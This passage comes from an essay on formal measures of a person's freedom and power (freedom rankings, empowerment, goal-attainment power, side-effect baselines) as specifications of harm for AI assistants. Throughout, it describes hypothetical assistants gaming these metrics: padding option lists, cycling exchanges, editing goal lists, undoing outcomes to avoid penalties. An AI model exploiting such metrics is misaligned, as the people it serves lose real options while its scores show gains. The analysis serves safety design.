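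The obvious repair is to reward variety. Pattanaik and Xu tried this in 2000 by sorting options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, then ranking each set by the smallest number of groups it can be divided into. The two cars form one group, while the train and a car form two, so the train and a car correctly rank higher. However, the method is crude because it treats any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees in between. If a bus counts as similar to a train, someone who has both and loses the bus has no less freedom by this measure, even if they live beside the bus stop.

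Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert proposed treating options as points in space and measuring freedom by the range they span. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) explains that, on this approach, an option that lies between existing ones adds nothing to the range. Adding a 20-degree setting to a heater with settings for 10 and 30 degrees would not increase the measured freedom, even though most people would use that setting. Klemisch-Ahlert also studied ways of combining range with the number of options, so that the middle setting would add some freedom.

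Bervoets and Gravel allow for degrees of similarity without requiring numerical measurements. One need only judge, for example, that walking differs more from taking the train than cycling does from driving. They prove that only one transitive ranking satisfies their three axioms, and it compares sets by their two most dissimilar members. If walking and the train are the most dissimilar of four ways to travel, those two alone rank as equally diverse as all four, so an assistant could take away the bicycle and the car without reducing the measured diversity. Bervoets and Gravel admit that such ties are counterintuitive, and suggest breaking them by comparing the next most dissimilar pair.

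Perhaps no rule of this kind can do everything we want. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) examines several proposals for a ranking that is sensitive to diversity but ignores preferences, and finds that each leads to impossibility results, meaning that no ranking can satisfy all the conditions at once. Much depends on how one measures the distance between an option and a set. These results do not rule out every ranking by diversity, since Bervoets and Gravel's is consistent, but it achieves consistency by ignoring all but two of the options.

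Like the two cars, a black suit and a white suit differ only in colour, but a man on his way to a funeral would not call them similar. Differences seem to matter when somebody might care about them, so judging similarity brings back the preferences that the measure was supposed to do without.

### The value of the best option

Sen attacked the axiom of equality without choice. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, he imagines two situations in which he goes home from the office. In one he may only hop on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. Each situation offers a single option, so under the axiom they give him equal freedom, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop as when he has to walk.

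The simplest ranking that uses preferences is *indirect utility*, which values a set as much as its best option. This is the standard economic test that Sen criticised in the case of budgets, though it does rate walking above hopping, as he wanted. David Kreps showed in 1979 that a complete and transitive ranking of sets has this form if, whenever set A is at least as good as set B, adding B's options to A brings no improvement.

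Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rankings that combine the quality of the best option with the number of options. If quality comes first and the number only breaks ties, losing an unwanted option counts as a loss, but the slightest improvement in the best option outweighs the loss of any number of others. If the number comes first, two bad options rank above one excellent one. Other rankings give each consideration a weight. Foster finds these combinations ad hoc until someone explains why an option the person will certainly not take has any value. This seems a fair complaint, since the weights need some basis.

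### Options for a change of mind

Kreps explained the preference for more options by pointing out that people may change their minds. This also applies to Jill, the new graduate, if she is undecided. Someone who books a restaurant today without knowing what they will want to eat tomorrow has a reason to prefer a longer menu, even though they will eat only one dish.

Kreps also proved a kind of converse. Suppose a complete and transitive ranking of finite sets meets two conditions: losing options never helps, and if adding some options to a set brings no gain, adding them still brings no gain after the set has grown in other ways. Then some list of possible future tastes, with probabilities, would produce exactly that ranking. The person ranks menus as if they were uncertain about their future tastes, whether or not they really are. Barberà and Birgit Grodal derived similar rankings from uncertainty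 about which options will be available. Even a diner with fixed tastes wants a longer menu if the kitchen may run out of their favourite dish.

Foster's *effective freedom* compares option sets using the preferences a person might turn out to have, without assigning those preferences probabilities. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every such preference. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of them.

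Let x be an evening of cards at the café, y a phone call to the older man's daughter, and z an evening with a book. The man ranks x over y over z when he feels sociable, and z over y over x when he wants quiet. In the morning he does not know which mood he will be in, but he will know by the time he has to choose.

{x, z} beats {y}, because he will prefer cards to the call if he is sociable and the book to the call if he is not. His ranking of the options reverses between the two moods, but {x, z} is better than {y} in both. {x} and {y} are not comparable, since cards are better in one mood and the call is better in the other. Effective freedom does not rank them, even as equals. Now suppose he has all three options and the assistant removes y. He still has his favourite in either mood, so he has lost nothing.

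That last verdict is uncomfortable, because the man has lost his evening calls to his daughter. London and Heidari's second condition would give the opposite answer. They treat company and quiet as goals he has at the same time, and the call offers some of both, which neither cards nor reading does. On Foster's account, company and quiet are moods he has one at a time, so he never needs an option that combines them. Whether losing the call counts as a loss therefore depends on whether he wants company and quiet together or by turns, and no description of the option set includes that.

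It also depends on when he has to decide. If the assistant asks him to commit by noon, he must choose before he knows his mood, and a cautious man may then prefer the call, since it is never his worst option. For such choices Sen proposed a stricter ranking, which places A at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every possible preference. Under this ranking {x, z} no longer ranks above {y}, because neither cards nor the book is at least as good as the call in both moods.

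How much effective freedom protects depends on how many preferences we treat as possible. If every preference is possible, losing any option counts as a loss, but the ranking can compare two sets only when one contains the other. If only one preference is possible, the ranking is the same as indirect utility. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) shows how to rank every pair of sets by counting the options each set *covers*, meaning those that the person could match or better from the set in every mood. {x, z} covers all three evenings, while {x, y} covers two. This count agrees with indirect utility when we know the person's preference exactly, and with the cardinality rule when we know nothing about it.

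### Arrow's version, with probabilities

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a concept of freedom has no operational meaning unless it can rank every pair of sets. He therefore gave each possible preference a probability and a utility function, and measured the freedom in a set by the expected utility of its best option:

F(A) = p₁ × (best utility in A under preference 1) + p₂ × (best utility in A under preference 2) + …

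Foster illustrates the formula with a filmgoer who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. With his utilities for the older man's evenings, x is worth 5, y is worth 0 and z is worth −3 in a sociable mood. In a quiet mood x is worth −5, y is worth 0 and z is worth 3. If each mood has a probability of one half, the results are:

| Option set | Best utility when sociable | Best utility when quiet | Freedom |
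|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| {y} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {z} | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| {x, y} | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| {y, z} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {x, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| {x, y, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Where effective freedom ranks two sets, Arrow's measure ranks them the same way. {x, z} still ranks above {y}, and removing y from the full set still does not reduce freedom. But {x} and {y} now tie, and every loss has a size. Locking the door lowers the man's freedom from 4 to 1.5, a loss of 2.5, while taking away his books would lower it by 1.5.

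These sizes rest on assumptions that are hard to check. If we double all the utilities for the quiet mood, {y, z} rises from 1.5 to 3 and overtakes {x, y}. The man's order of preference in each mood stays the same, and the only change is in how much we think a good quiet evening is worth compared with a good sociable one. We can learn little about that from his behaviour in either mood.

The probabilities matter more for an AI system because it will estimate them from what it has seen. Suppose the assistant has watched the man read on nine evenings out of ten and concludes that the chance of a sociable mood is one in ten. The full set is now worth 3.2 and the set without cards 2.7, so the lock reduces the value of his options by only 0.5. If the assistant becomes certain that he will want to read, the measured loss falls to zero. The more confident the system is about what a person wants,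 the less freedom it needs to leave them, even if it is wrong.

Effective freedom is safer in this respect because a mood with a one-in-ten chance counts as much as any other. Foster shows that, for given utilities, Arrow's comparison of two sets holds under all possible probabilities exactly when effective freedom ranks them the same way. A developer who doesn't trust the assistant's predictions therefore has a reason to use effective freedom and accept that some pairs of sets remain unranked, though the developer still has to decide which moods to include.

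### Can a measure leave values out?

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think a measure of freedom should not include preferences, because what people are free to do does not depend on what they want to do. Hillel Steiner's measure is one of the simplest of this kind. It divides the number of actions on a list that a person is free to perform by the total number on the list. If the list has four ways to spend the evening and the locked door rules out one, the man scores three quarters, whichever he prefers.

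A measure of freedom that ignores wants is attractive for specifying harm because an assistant cannot improve its score by talking the man out of cards. If wants count, a person might even become freer by wanting less. But Sen's example of hopping home shows the drawback of ignoring wants. In his view, we cannot separate effective freedom from our preferences.

Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate the amount of freedom in a set from the value of that freedom. Barberà and colleagues credit this distinction to van Hees and also cite Carter. We can then say that hopping and walking offer the same amount of freedom but that the freedom to walk is worth more. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) also distinguishes freedom from freedom of choice, and argues that a person can gain one without the other. He suggests that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms caused trouble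 because economists and philosophers had not distinguished the two. On this view, a second car may increase a traveller's freedom even if it does not increase their freedom of choice.

Robert Sugden takes a position between Sen's and Carter's. He and Peter Jones argued in 1982 that preferences matter, but that the relevant ones are those a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position, which may not include the chooser's own. An option is *significant* if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else in the set. A choice between a good apple and a rotten one is not significant, because it requires no thought.

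Jones and Sugden also found that this idea conflicts with equality without choice, given two further principles: adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, because walking is significant. {hop} and {walk} offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. {walk} and {walk, hop} also offer equal freedom, because hopping is insignificant. So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, which is impossible.

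*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) proves a related theorem from conditions that are weaker in some important respects, and concludes that freedom of choice has no value in itself. A less drastic response to Jones and Sugden's version is to give up equality without choice, as Sen does. But even if Gustafsson is right, Kreps's reason for valuing options still holds, because it doesn't depend on their being valuable in themselves. Gustafsson's conclusion would be more damaging in Jill's case if she had been certain all along that she wanted to teach.

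Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, in an exchange with Carter and Kramer, argued that leaving preferences out altogether also has counterintuitive results. The most serious difficulty for a harm specification is probably deciding how finely to divide the options. If the man's telephone can reach a thousand numbers and each counts as one option, blocking his daughter's number removes only one of them. To treat this as a serious loss, we have to say that the call to his daughter differs from the other 999 in a way that matters. Carter could consistently reply that the amount of freedom lost is tiny and only its value is large, but a harm specification would then have to measure that value to distinguish serious losses from trivial ones.

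Sugden's version seems the most useful of these for AI. It protects options that the man does not currently want, and the assistant cannot shrink the list of reasonable preferences by persuading him or predicting his moods. Its weakness is that someone must decide which preferences are reasonable, and Jones and Sugden take the list as given.

### What each rule would forbid

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. Different freedom rankings make different options essential. If a developer forbids an assistant to reduce its user's freedom, these are the options it must leave alone. For the man's three evenings (cards, a call or a book), the rules give the following results:

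| Rule | What the assistant may not remove | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | Any of the three | Swap any option for a worse one |
| Similarity groups, if cards and the call both count as company | The book, or cards and the call together | Remove either cards or the call |
| Most dissimilar pair, if this is cards and the book | Cards or the book | Remove the call |
| Indirect utility, when he wants quiet | The book | Remove cards and the call |
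| Effective freedom | Cards or the book | Remove the call |
| Arrow's measure, with equal probabilities | Cards or the book | Remove the call, or make up for a loss with a gain elsewhere |

Indirect utility permits locking the door on a quiet evening. The similarity groups also permit it, because the man can still have company by telephone. The other rules forbid it, though the cardinality rule does so only if nothing else changes. An assistant could lock the door, offer two new crossword puzzles and report that the man is freer. Effective freedom is harder to inflate this way, because a puzzle he would never choose adds nothing to it.

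A developer who uses effective freedom has to decide how to treat option sets that this measure cannot compare. Suppose the man's only option is cards, and the assistant replaces it with the call. The rule "never leave the person with less freedom" allows the exchange, because the new set does not rank lower. A stricter rule, "always leave at least as much", forbids it, along with many exchanges that the man would welcome. The stricter rule seems better for a system acting without permission, since the man can still agree to an exchange himself.

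Counting essential options is a compromise between quantity and quality. Puppe and Xu studied a rule that pools two sets, finds the essential options in the pool, and favours whichever set contains more of them. This rule can rank sets in a cycle. For example, the options might be one excellent café, three poor cafés that nobody would visit if the excellent one were open, a cinema and a concert hall. The rule ranks the three poor cafés above the cinema and concert hall, by three essential options to two. It ranks the cinema and concert hall above the excellent café by two to one, and the excellent café above the three poor ones by one to none. An assistant that used this rule as its objective could exchange one set for another forever and record an improvement each time.

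Even with a consistent ranking, checking one action at a time can miss a loss of freedom, because an option that is inessential now may become essential when others are gone. If the man's house has a front door and a back door, either will get him to the café, so neither is essential while the other is open. Suppose his assistant locks the front door at six, just as a separate security system locks the back. Each checks its own action against the options he had just before six and correctly detects no loss, but together they stop him from getting to the café.

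## How is a person's control over the future measured in reinforcement learning?

Freedom rankings assume that people get whichever option they choose. Reinforcement learning models the actions they take to try to get it. To spend the evening at the café, the older man has to open his front door and climb the hill, and either action may fail.

Researchers describe such situations with states, actions and probabilities. A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, for example "man in the hall, door shut, pavement icy". An *action* is something the man can do in that state, such as turning the handle. A model of the world gives the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. Ice, weak legs and an electronic lock all change these probabilities, so the model includes conversion factors that a list of options leaves out.

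### Empowerment

The simplest measure of control is the number of actions a person can take. Players of the board game Othello use this as a rule of thumb, since a position with more legal moves is usually better. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a similar measure that would apply to any creature. They thought that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. But counting actions is a flawed measure of control, because different actions may have the same result and the same action may have different results.

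They solved both problems with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Suppose someone sees only how the man's evening ended and tries to work out what he did at six o'clock. If the ending always reveals his action, his actions have a lot of influence. If the evening ends the same way whatever he does, the ending reveals nothing and he has no influence. *Mutual information* is the average amount that the ending reveals about the action. Its unit is the bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. For an action A and a later state S:

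I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the ending before anyone knows what he did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. The result also depends on how often he takes each action. *Empowerment* is the highest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce, a quantity that engineers call the capacity of a channel:

Empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

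If each of the man's four actions is certain to lead to a different evening, the maximum comes from taking each equally often, and his empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the telephone is dead, trying to call his daughter leaves him in his chair with a book. Two actions then have the same result, so only three different results remain and his empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Locking the front door instead would have the same effect if he reads whenever he finds it locked.

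Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. Suppose the man can ask the assistant for the radio or for a record, and one time in ten it plays the wrong one. If he asks for each equally often, the uncertainty about what will play is 1 bit. Knowing his request reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so his empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the assistant ignores his request and picks one at random, his empowerment is zero.

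The same definition works for sequences of actions and for states several steps later, but one has to choose how far ahead to look. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains that the measure includes only what the agent can reach within that horizon. If the café is twenty minutes away and the horizon is ten minutes, locking the door does not reduce the man's measured control.

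Empowerment suits the locked-door example because it measures what people could do and ignores what they do. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing whatever controls an agent and studying the "empty shell" of its body. A man who reads every night therefore has the same empowerment as one who goes out, and the lock reduces it by 0.42 bits for each of them. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), begins with the similar point that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

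It also distinguishes the influence a person has from the states he can reach. Suppose the assistant has the man driven to the café every evening, whatever he does. A measure of which states he can reach shows no loss, but his actions no longer affect whether he gets there. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give this as a reason to measure the influence of people's actions as well as the states that remain open.

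### Effective empowerment and the man who always reads

Finding the maximum requires considering every possible pattern of behaviour, which is hard in a large environment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) leave out this step in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their *effective empowerment* is the amount of information a person's actions carry about later states, given how the person actually behaves. It is added up over time, with less weight on later moments. A developer can estimate it from records of ordinary behaviour. Myers and colleagues also see an advantage in crediting an assistant for helping people reach the states they want, rather than just any states.

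The change has an odd consequence. Mutual information is symmetrical, so we can also write it as the uncertainty about the action minus what remains once we know the result:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A)

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) bases its method for training coding assistants on an upper limit on empowerment. A person's effective empowerment at any moment can't exceed the uncertainty about what the person will do next. If the man reads every evening, there is no uncertainty about his choice, so his score is zero whether the door is open or locked. If he goes out one evening in ten, his score is at most 0.47 bits. If he chose among his four options at random, with equal probability, his score could reach 2 bits. An assistant could therefore raise his score by making him less predictable.

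This property is useful to Ellis and colleagues, who train their assistant to write predictable code so that the programmer can concentrate on real decisions. Programmers write a lot of this routine code, and few would feel less free if the assistant wrote it for them. But if the man phones his daughter at seven every evening, the call is just as predictable, and he would probably object if the assistant made it for him.

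Effective empowerment is easy to confuse with ordinary empowerment. Yang and colleagues imagine two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. Their formula for effective empowerment uses the agents' actual behaviour, so the key adds nothing if its owner never uses it. Yet they hold that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses to stay inside, which is instead true of ordinary empowerment.

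Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average level of success. They assume that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that every state is eventually reachable. These assumptions may be reasonable for a large population with varied aims, but they don't fit one person with settled habits, whose unused options a harm specification is supposed to protect.

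### Influence that nobody wants

Ordinary empowerment counts the man's ability to go out even if he never does. It also counts influence that serves no purpose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks all four goals but leaves the person a board with seven switches. At each move the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment.

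Another robot freezes the switches and guarantees that the person can reach any of the four goals. The person can reach one of them on the first, second or third move, or never, so there are 13 possible histories, which gives an empowerment of about 3.70 bits. An assistant that compared the two situations by empowerment would choose the one with working switches. Adding more switches widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

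Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they ask for. If the assistant plays a record whenever the man asks for the radio, and the radio whenever he asks for a record, his empowerment is still a full bit, because his request can be inferred from the result. He can allow for the reversal if he notices it, but otherwise he will get the wrong thing every time.

### The chance of reaching a goal

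Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to avoid these problems. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the man is playing cards. For each possible goal, the system asks how likely he would be to achieve it if he had it. Writing C(s, g) for this capability in state s with goal g, the rules are:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if the goal does not hold and nothing more can happen.
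- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so that a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach. One computes C backwards from the goal. Suppose γ is 0.95, the man gets up the icy hill four times out of five, and his stiff front door opens nine times out of ten. If the door sticks or he fails to get up the hill, he cannot reach the café that night. At the bottom of the hill, his capability to reach the café is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. In the hall, it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.65.

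Because C is a probability, it can reflect the loss of a spare route, which many freedom rankings don't. If the man's front and back doors each work 90% of the time, independently of each other, his chance of getting out is 99%. Locking the front door lowers it to 90%, which counts as a loss even though he can still get out through the back.

Heitzig and Potham support these rules with six axioms. For instance, capability must depend only on the probabilities of what would happen, must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and must rise if the prospects at the next step improve. The axioms don't quite determine the formula, because they also allow C to be transformed before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest version and call this a pragmatic choice.

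### Adding up the goals

To get one number for a person, which they call individual power and which we can call goal-attainment power, Heitzig and Potham raise each capability to a power ζ, add the results and take the logarithm:

Goal-attainment power = log₂ of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all possible goals g

Here the axioms do most of the work. There are seven:

1. *Neutrality*: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
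2. *Monotonicity*: a higher capability for any goal means more power, and small changes have small effects.
3. *Independence*: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it does not affect which situation gives more power.
4. *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
5. *Reliability*: shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
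6. *Delay*: discounting every capability by the same factor does not change the order of situations.
7. *Additivity*: if a person's life has two unconnected parts, the total power is the sum of the power in each.

The first four axioms imply that the measure must add up some function of each capability. The reliability axiom requires this function to curve upwards, so that raising a chance from 50% to 100% counts for more than raising it from 0% to 50%. The delay axiom narrows the function to a power of C with an exponent above 1, and the additivity axiom introduces the logarithm.

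With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, four certain goals give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two goals are certain and the other two each have a 50% chance, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which gives about 1.32 bits. Choosing between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but choosing between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of outcomes, gives 0 bits, because 4 × 0.25 = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

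The axioms require only that the exponent exceed 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes happens scores log₂ k. If chance decides and all k are equally likely, an exponent of 2 gives the opposite score, −log₂ k. The argument is more elegant than persuasive, because it implies that a man has less power if a coin toss decides his evening than if he gets the same evening every night, although he has no say in either case.

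Reliability is the most debatable axiom for a definition of harm. Suppose the man has a 60% chance of getting to the café and a 40% chance of reaching his daughter by phone. An assistant could focus on the café, change the chances to 80% and 20%, and record a gain in power, because the sum of the squared chances would rise from 0.52 to 0.68. He might reasonably feel that he had lost his daughter for the sake of his card games. When Heitzig and Potham add power across people, they use a rule with the opposite tendency, to protect whoever has least, but they don't extend that protection to a person's least attainable goals.

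### How the two measures are related

Goal-attainment power and empowerment are both logarithms with the bit as their unit, so we can compare them directly. In the following cases the man acts once, each possible result is a goal, and there is no discounting:

| Situation | Empowerment | Power, exponent 1 | Power, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four certain results | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three certain results | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
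| Two results, wrong one 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Two results, decided by a coin | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The same result whatever he does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham prove that, in such single choices, power with an exponent of 1 is never less than empowerment if the person is fully rational. With higher exponents, power is never less than a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for uncertain results. The proof requires every result to count as a goal. This requirement matters because, on the board of switches, none of the person's 9 bits of empowerment helps with any of the four goals.

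Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if no two goals can be achieved together, high goal-attainment power guarantees at least some empowerment. For example, anyone who is certain to reach whichever of four such goals they pursue must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. However, no amount of empowerment guarantees that a person can reach even one goal.

Even without useless switches, the measures often rank states differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and treated every outcome as a goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score derived from goal-attainment power. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

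One reason is that empowerment can count failures as outcomes. The man in the earlier example can choose between two evenings that are certain and two that work out half the time. If a failed attempt leaves him reading in his chair, his empowerment is 1.32 bits, the same as his power. If it leaves him stranded on the icy pavement, his empowerment rises to 1.77 bits, because his actions can now bring about one more outcome. His power does not change unless being stranded is on the list of goals.

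### People who make mistakes

Empowerment assumes that a person could carry out any pattern of actions, whereas goal-attainment power depends on how the system expects the person to behave. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their paper, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise choose imperfectly, with a higher chance of picking actions that serve their goal.

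Suppose the man picks the evening he wants from a menu and is nine times as likely to choose it as any other particular item. The chance that he gets what he wants falls as the menu grows:

| Items on the menu | Chance of choosing the right one | Power, exponent 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 | 2 |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 | 3 |
| 16 | 38% | 1.17 | 4 |
| 100 | 8% | −0.53 | 6.64 |

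His goal-attainment power is highest with eight items, while his empowerment keeps growing as more are added. An assistant scored on his empowerment would therefore gain by offering him dozens of crossword puzzles, even though this would reduce his goal-attainment power.

A model of behaviour can also include what people believe. If the assistant falsely says that the café has closed, the man's empowerment stays the same. But a model that includes his beliefs predicts that he would stay at home even if he wanted to play cards. His capability for that goal therefore falls, much as it would in London and Heidari's model.

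The weakness is that the measured loss now depends on how the system models the person. The man who reads every night keeps his full score as long as the model predicts that he would go out if he wanted to. If the model treats his reading as a habit that he would follow whatever he wanted, his capability to reach the café is zero, and the measured loss from the lock is zero too. His behaviour alone can't show which model is right, since he reads every night in either case.

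The model is also not meant to be entirely realistic. Heitzig and Potham had the system assume that people expect the worst of any action it has not promised to avoid. They say they chose this assumption to encourage the system to make promises, not for realism. This may be a good way to design an assistant, but unrealistic predictions of the man's behaviour give a poor estimate of what he has lost.

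### Counting, again

When outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of future states an agent can reach. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* notes that an agent that maximises it then heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states. Goal-attainment power is also the logarithm of a count when a person can reach each goal with certainty. In these cases, both measures rank option sets exactly as the cardinality rule does. They improve on that rule by handling chance, and goal-attainment power also handles mistakes, but blocking one of a thousand telephone numbers still lowers the man's score by only 0.0014 bits, even if that number is his daughter's.

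The neutrality axiom has much the same effect as Pattanaik and Xu's axiom of equality without choice. It keeps the designers' opinions about good lives out of the formula, but it also means that the formula treats trivial and important goals alike.

Sen's capability approach inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure, which also takes conversion factors into account. However, the measure has no thresholds, so a gain elsewhere can make up for going hungry. London and Heidari's first condition would rule out this trade-off because it requires that a decent life remain open.

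Another difference is that a capability set contains whole lives, while goal-attainment power treats goals one at a time. Suppose the man can afford enough food or a telephone but not both. If "enough food" and "a telephone" are the only goals on the list, he can reach either for certain and has 1 bit of power, the same as if he could afford both. The measure reflects his difficulty only if "both" is also a goal. He then has 1 bit, compared with 1.58 if he could afford both.

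Heitzig and Potham object that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of meaning and a list of basic capabilities that is hard to compile. Their own measure requires much less of that understanding, but it still needs a list of goals.

### Which differences count?

Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that someone has to decide when two results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if we look only at the page, but different results if we include what the reader feels. They proposed counting only differences the agent can perceive. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead specifies a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control.

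The choice can change the size of a loss enormously. Here is the cost of locking the man's front door under three descriptions of the same evening, if every result is certain:

| How we divide his evenings | Before | After | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In or out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cards, cooking, phoning, reading | 2 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| The same, but each of fifty books counts separately | 5.73 | 5.70 | 0.03 |

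If the assistant learns to tell the person's books apart, the person's measured freedom rises from 2 bits to 5.73 bits, although he has gained nothing. A developer who wants to measure a loss therefore has to use the same description before and after the loss.

Goal-attainment power offers a partial solution. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. We can describe the room in full detail and still have a single goal, "clean". But the measurement then depends on how we list the goals. The lock reduces this power by 0.42 bits if "reading" is one goal, but by 0.03 bits if every book is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that this leaves room for error and manipulation.

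They suggest removing the choice by making every state a goal, at least in some models. The results then depend entirely on how finely the model describes the world. In the 2025 version, they rejected a similar idea because such goals seemed too specific and would work poorly when someone refined the model.

They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. Fifty nearly identical books would then not distort the measure if together they got no more weight than "reading". The weighting would also make the measured loss depend on the assistant's predictions, as in Arrow's measure.

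Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system which maximises goal-attainment power can exploit the choice of goals. If the assistant can edit the list of goals, it can raise the measured power much more easily by adding fifty books to the list than by clearing the ice from the hill. Perhaps the best protection is for people to draw up the list in advance and keep it out of the assistant's control.

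## Freedom lost compared with what?

The measures described so far score one situation at a time, but a loss is a difference between two. If the older man could not open his stiff front door before the assistant came, locking it at six takes away an evening out compared with yesterday, but nothing compared with life without the assistant.

The *baseline* is the situation we compare with to decide whether someone has lost freedom. It could be the earlier situation, what would have happened if the system had done nothing, what a reference policy would have led to, or what the person is morally entitled to. Each of these baselines gives absurd results in some cases.

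### Where each baseline misfires

The earlier state is the easiest to record, but things also change for reasons unconnected with the system. If the man's knees are getting worse, he will have fewer options next winter whatever the assistant does, and comparing next winter with this one would wrongly attribute the decline to the assistant. An agent trained on this baseline may also prevent changes that nobody wants prevented. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a toy simulation of a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task was to reach a goal square, which it could do without touching the belt. When it was penalised for losing access to states it could have reached at the start, it took the dish away, because once the customer had eaten the sushi, it could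 no longer reach any state in which the sushi was uneaten.

Comparing with what would have happened if the system had done nothing solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the man falls in the hall and the assistant does not call an ambulance. It has done what the baseline describes, so the measured loss is zero however badly he is hurt. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures the harm from releasing a prediction by how much releasing it raises the risk compared with withholding it, and acknowledges that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. When doing nothing would be disastrous, the baseline can also leave lesser harms unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing, so it receives no penalty for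 spilling coffee.

A further problem is *offsetting*. In another of their tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that the outcome was the same as if it had done nothing. An assistant rewarded for freeing a jammed door might jam it again for the same reason.

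The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline called *stepwise inaction*. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline resets at every step, so it can miss gradual losses. Suppose the assistant runs one errand a day that the man would otherwise have walked, and each errand lowers his chance of getting up the hill by half a percent of its current value. A rule that ignores losses below 1% permits every errand, yet after a year his chance is about a sixth of what it was.

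Comparing the assistant with a reference policy, such as what a competent carer would do, gives the right result for the fall in the hall, because the carer would call for help. However, whatever the policy recommends then counts as harmless. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the reference policy is to prescribe the drug, the doctor counts as having done no harm. The choice of policy also determines how demanding the test is. Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random as their reference, which is a lower standard than a competent carer.

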